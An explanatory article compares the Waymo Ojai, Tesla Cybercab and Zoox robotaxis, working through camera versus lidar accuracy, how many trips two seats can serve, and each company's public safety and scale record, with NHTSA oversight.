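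Waymo's hardware for each Ojai costs an estimated $20,000 to $25,000, which is most of the price of a complete Tesla Cybercab. Tesla can also collect video from similar cameras on its customers' cars, which drive far more miles than any robotaxi fleet.

Waymo's trouble with floods and school buses in 2026 gives this argument some support, because more sensors would not have corrected its cars' bad decisions.

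One argument for lidar and radar is that cameras judge distance less accurately the farther away an object is. Suppose a camera records 35 pixels per degree of view. A car 1.8 metres wide would span about 72 pixels at 50 metres and 24 at 150 metres. If the software judged distance from width alone and misplaced the edge by one pixel, it would be wrong by about 0.7 metres at 50 metres and 6 metres at 150 metres. This error grows with the square of the distance, whereas lidar's timing error stays about the same.

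Real systems use many frames and do much better than this. A 6-metre error at 150 metres also rarely matters, because the car has time to correct it. The greater danger is that the camera doesn't detect the object at all, for example when a dark car has stopped on an unlit road or low sun is shining into the lens. Lidar or radar may still detect it in those conditions.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, the cameras and the lidar each miss such a car once in 1,000 encounters. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss it in the same encounter only once in a million. But heavy rain affects both sensors. If it blinded both once in 10,000 encounters, the combined system would fail at roughly that rate, which is a hundred times worse than if the failures were unrelated but still ten times better than either sensor alone. A second type of sensor can therefore be valuable even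 when it shares some of the first one's weaknesses.

The road evidence so far is much stronger for combining cameras with lidar and radar than for using cameras alone. Waymo's cars use all three and have a low injury-crash rate, while Tesla has no comparable public analysis. This doesn't show that cameras alone can't reach the same standard. Waymo also differs from Tesla in its maps, software and years of testing, so its low crash rate can't be attributed entirely to its sensors.

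NHTSA is developing performance standards for automated vehicles with an industry standards group, SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, which Axios reported would take about three years. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that the agency was moving towards mass deployment without evidence that the vehicles are safe. Her criticism is too sweeping for Waymo, given its crash record, but fair for companies that have published much less safety data.

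### How many trips fit in two seats?

Most people who order a ride travel alone or with one other person. *The impact of ride-hailing on vehicle miles traveled* (Henao and Marshall, 2019) found an average of 1.4 passengers per ride across 416 Uber and Lyft rides in the Denver area, with one of the two researchers driving.

At that average, a two-seater could carry the passengers on at least 80 percent of trips. Suppose 100 rides carry 140 passengers. Every ride has at least one passenger, which leaves 40 others. A ride with three or more people accounts for at least two of those 40, so there can be at most 20 such rides.

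The true share is probably higher, since some of the 40 would be travelling in pairs. One simple assumption is that each larger party size is less common than the one before it by the same proportion. With an average of 1.4, this gives:

| Passengers | Share of rides | Share that a vehicle with this many seats could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 20% | 92% |
| 3 | 6% | 98% |
| 4 | 2% | 99% |

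By this estimate, the Cybercab could serve about 92 percent of trips and the Ojai or Zoox's robotaxi about 99 percent. At Waymo's volume of more than 500,000 paid rides a week, a fleet of only two-seaters would have to turn away or split up roughly 40,000 parties a week.

The estimate has several weaknesses. It comes from one driver in one region, and it includes shared rides, in which strangers travel together. Large groups often order a bigger vehicle, so the driver of an ordinary car would carry fewer of them. Las Vegas, with its groups of tourists, may differ from Denver. The Cybercab's 20.1 cubic feet of cargo space should be plenty for two people's bags, but a parent with two small children can't use the car.

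Tesla can deal with much of this by sending a Model Y to larger parties. A mixed fleet makes sense if the small car is much cheaper to run, because most trips don't need the extra seats. But the right type of car may not be nearby when somebody orders a ride. Waymo can send any Ojai to nearly any customer, but it uses a large, expensive van even for the 71 percent of trips with one person.

Zoox's facing seats suit groups who want to talk, and nobody has to sit apart in the front, as the fourth rider does in the Ojai. The symmetrical body also lets the vehicle leave a dead end without turning round. But when it is full, two people must ride backwards, which makes some passengers feel sick.

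None of the three layouts has solved wheelchair access, and none of the vehicles has been reported to carry a passenger seated in a wheelchair on a public driverless trip.

### What has each company shown on public roads?

Waymo has shown that it can run the Ojai as a paid, driverless service in several cities at once. It has yet to demonstrate that the van can carry the public in snow or to satisfy California that its cars are safe on freeways, and it does not yet have the 20,000-vehicle fleet it plans.

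Zoox has shown that a vehicle without manual controls can carry the public. Funk reported in July that, according to Zoox, more than half a million people had ridden in one. Waymo provides about half a million paid rides every week. By mid-August, NHTSA had logged 156 crashes involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode, few of which caused injury or damage. Calculating a crash rate or comparing this count with Waymo's would require mileage figures. Zoox has announced services in Austin and Miami and plans to offer rides through Uber in Los Angeles in 2027.

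Tesla has shown paid rides in the Cybercab, but its claims about scale and safety are harder to check. In September, TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported that the robotaxi fleet had driven one million miles unsupervised. On December 3, Tesla reported a total of more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. Driving the other 9 million in three months would have required about 700 cars, each covering 1,000 miles every week, which is Waymo's rate. That is possible if Tesla expanded quickly, but the December total may also include miles driven with a safety monitor on board, which the September figure left out.

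Musk also said he knew of "zero injuries". At Waymo's rate, 10 million miles would produce about seven injury crashes, including those in which another driver hit the robotaxi. The chance of having none would be about one in 800. Either Tesla's cars are considerably safer than Waymo's, which would be remarkable for a new service, or Musk was counting injuries differently.

NHTSA is also reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, of speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three video links as the petitioner's evidence and reports no crashes. The agency has not decided whether to open a full investigation.

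Tesla plans to sell "a few" Cybercabs to customers in December and more in 2027. In November, Potter listed eight cities in Texas and Florida as Tesla's robotaxi territory, but that list covers the whole service, not just the Cybercab, which was not due in Miami until December 10. Tesla has named Las Vegas and Arizona as its next destinations. Waymo and Zoox already carry paying passengers in Las Vegas, so the city could become the first where customers can try all three vehicles.
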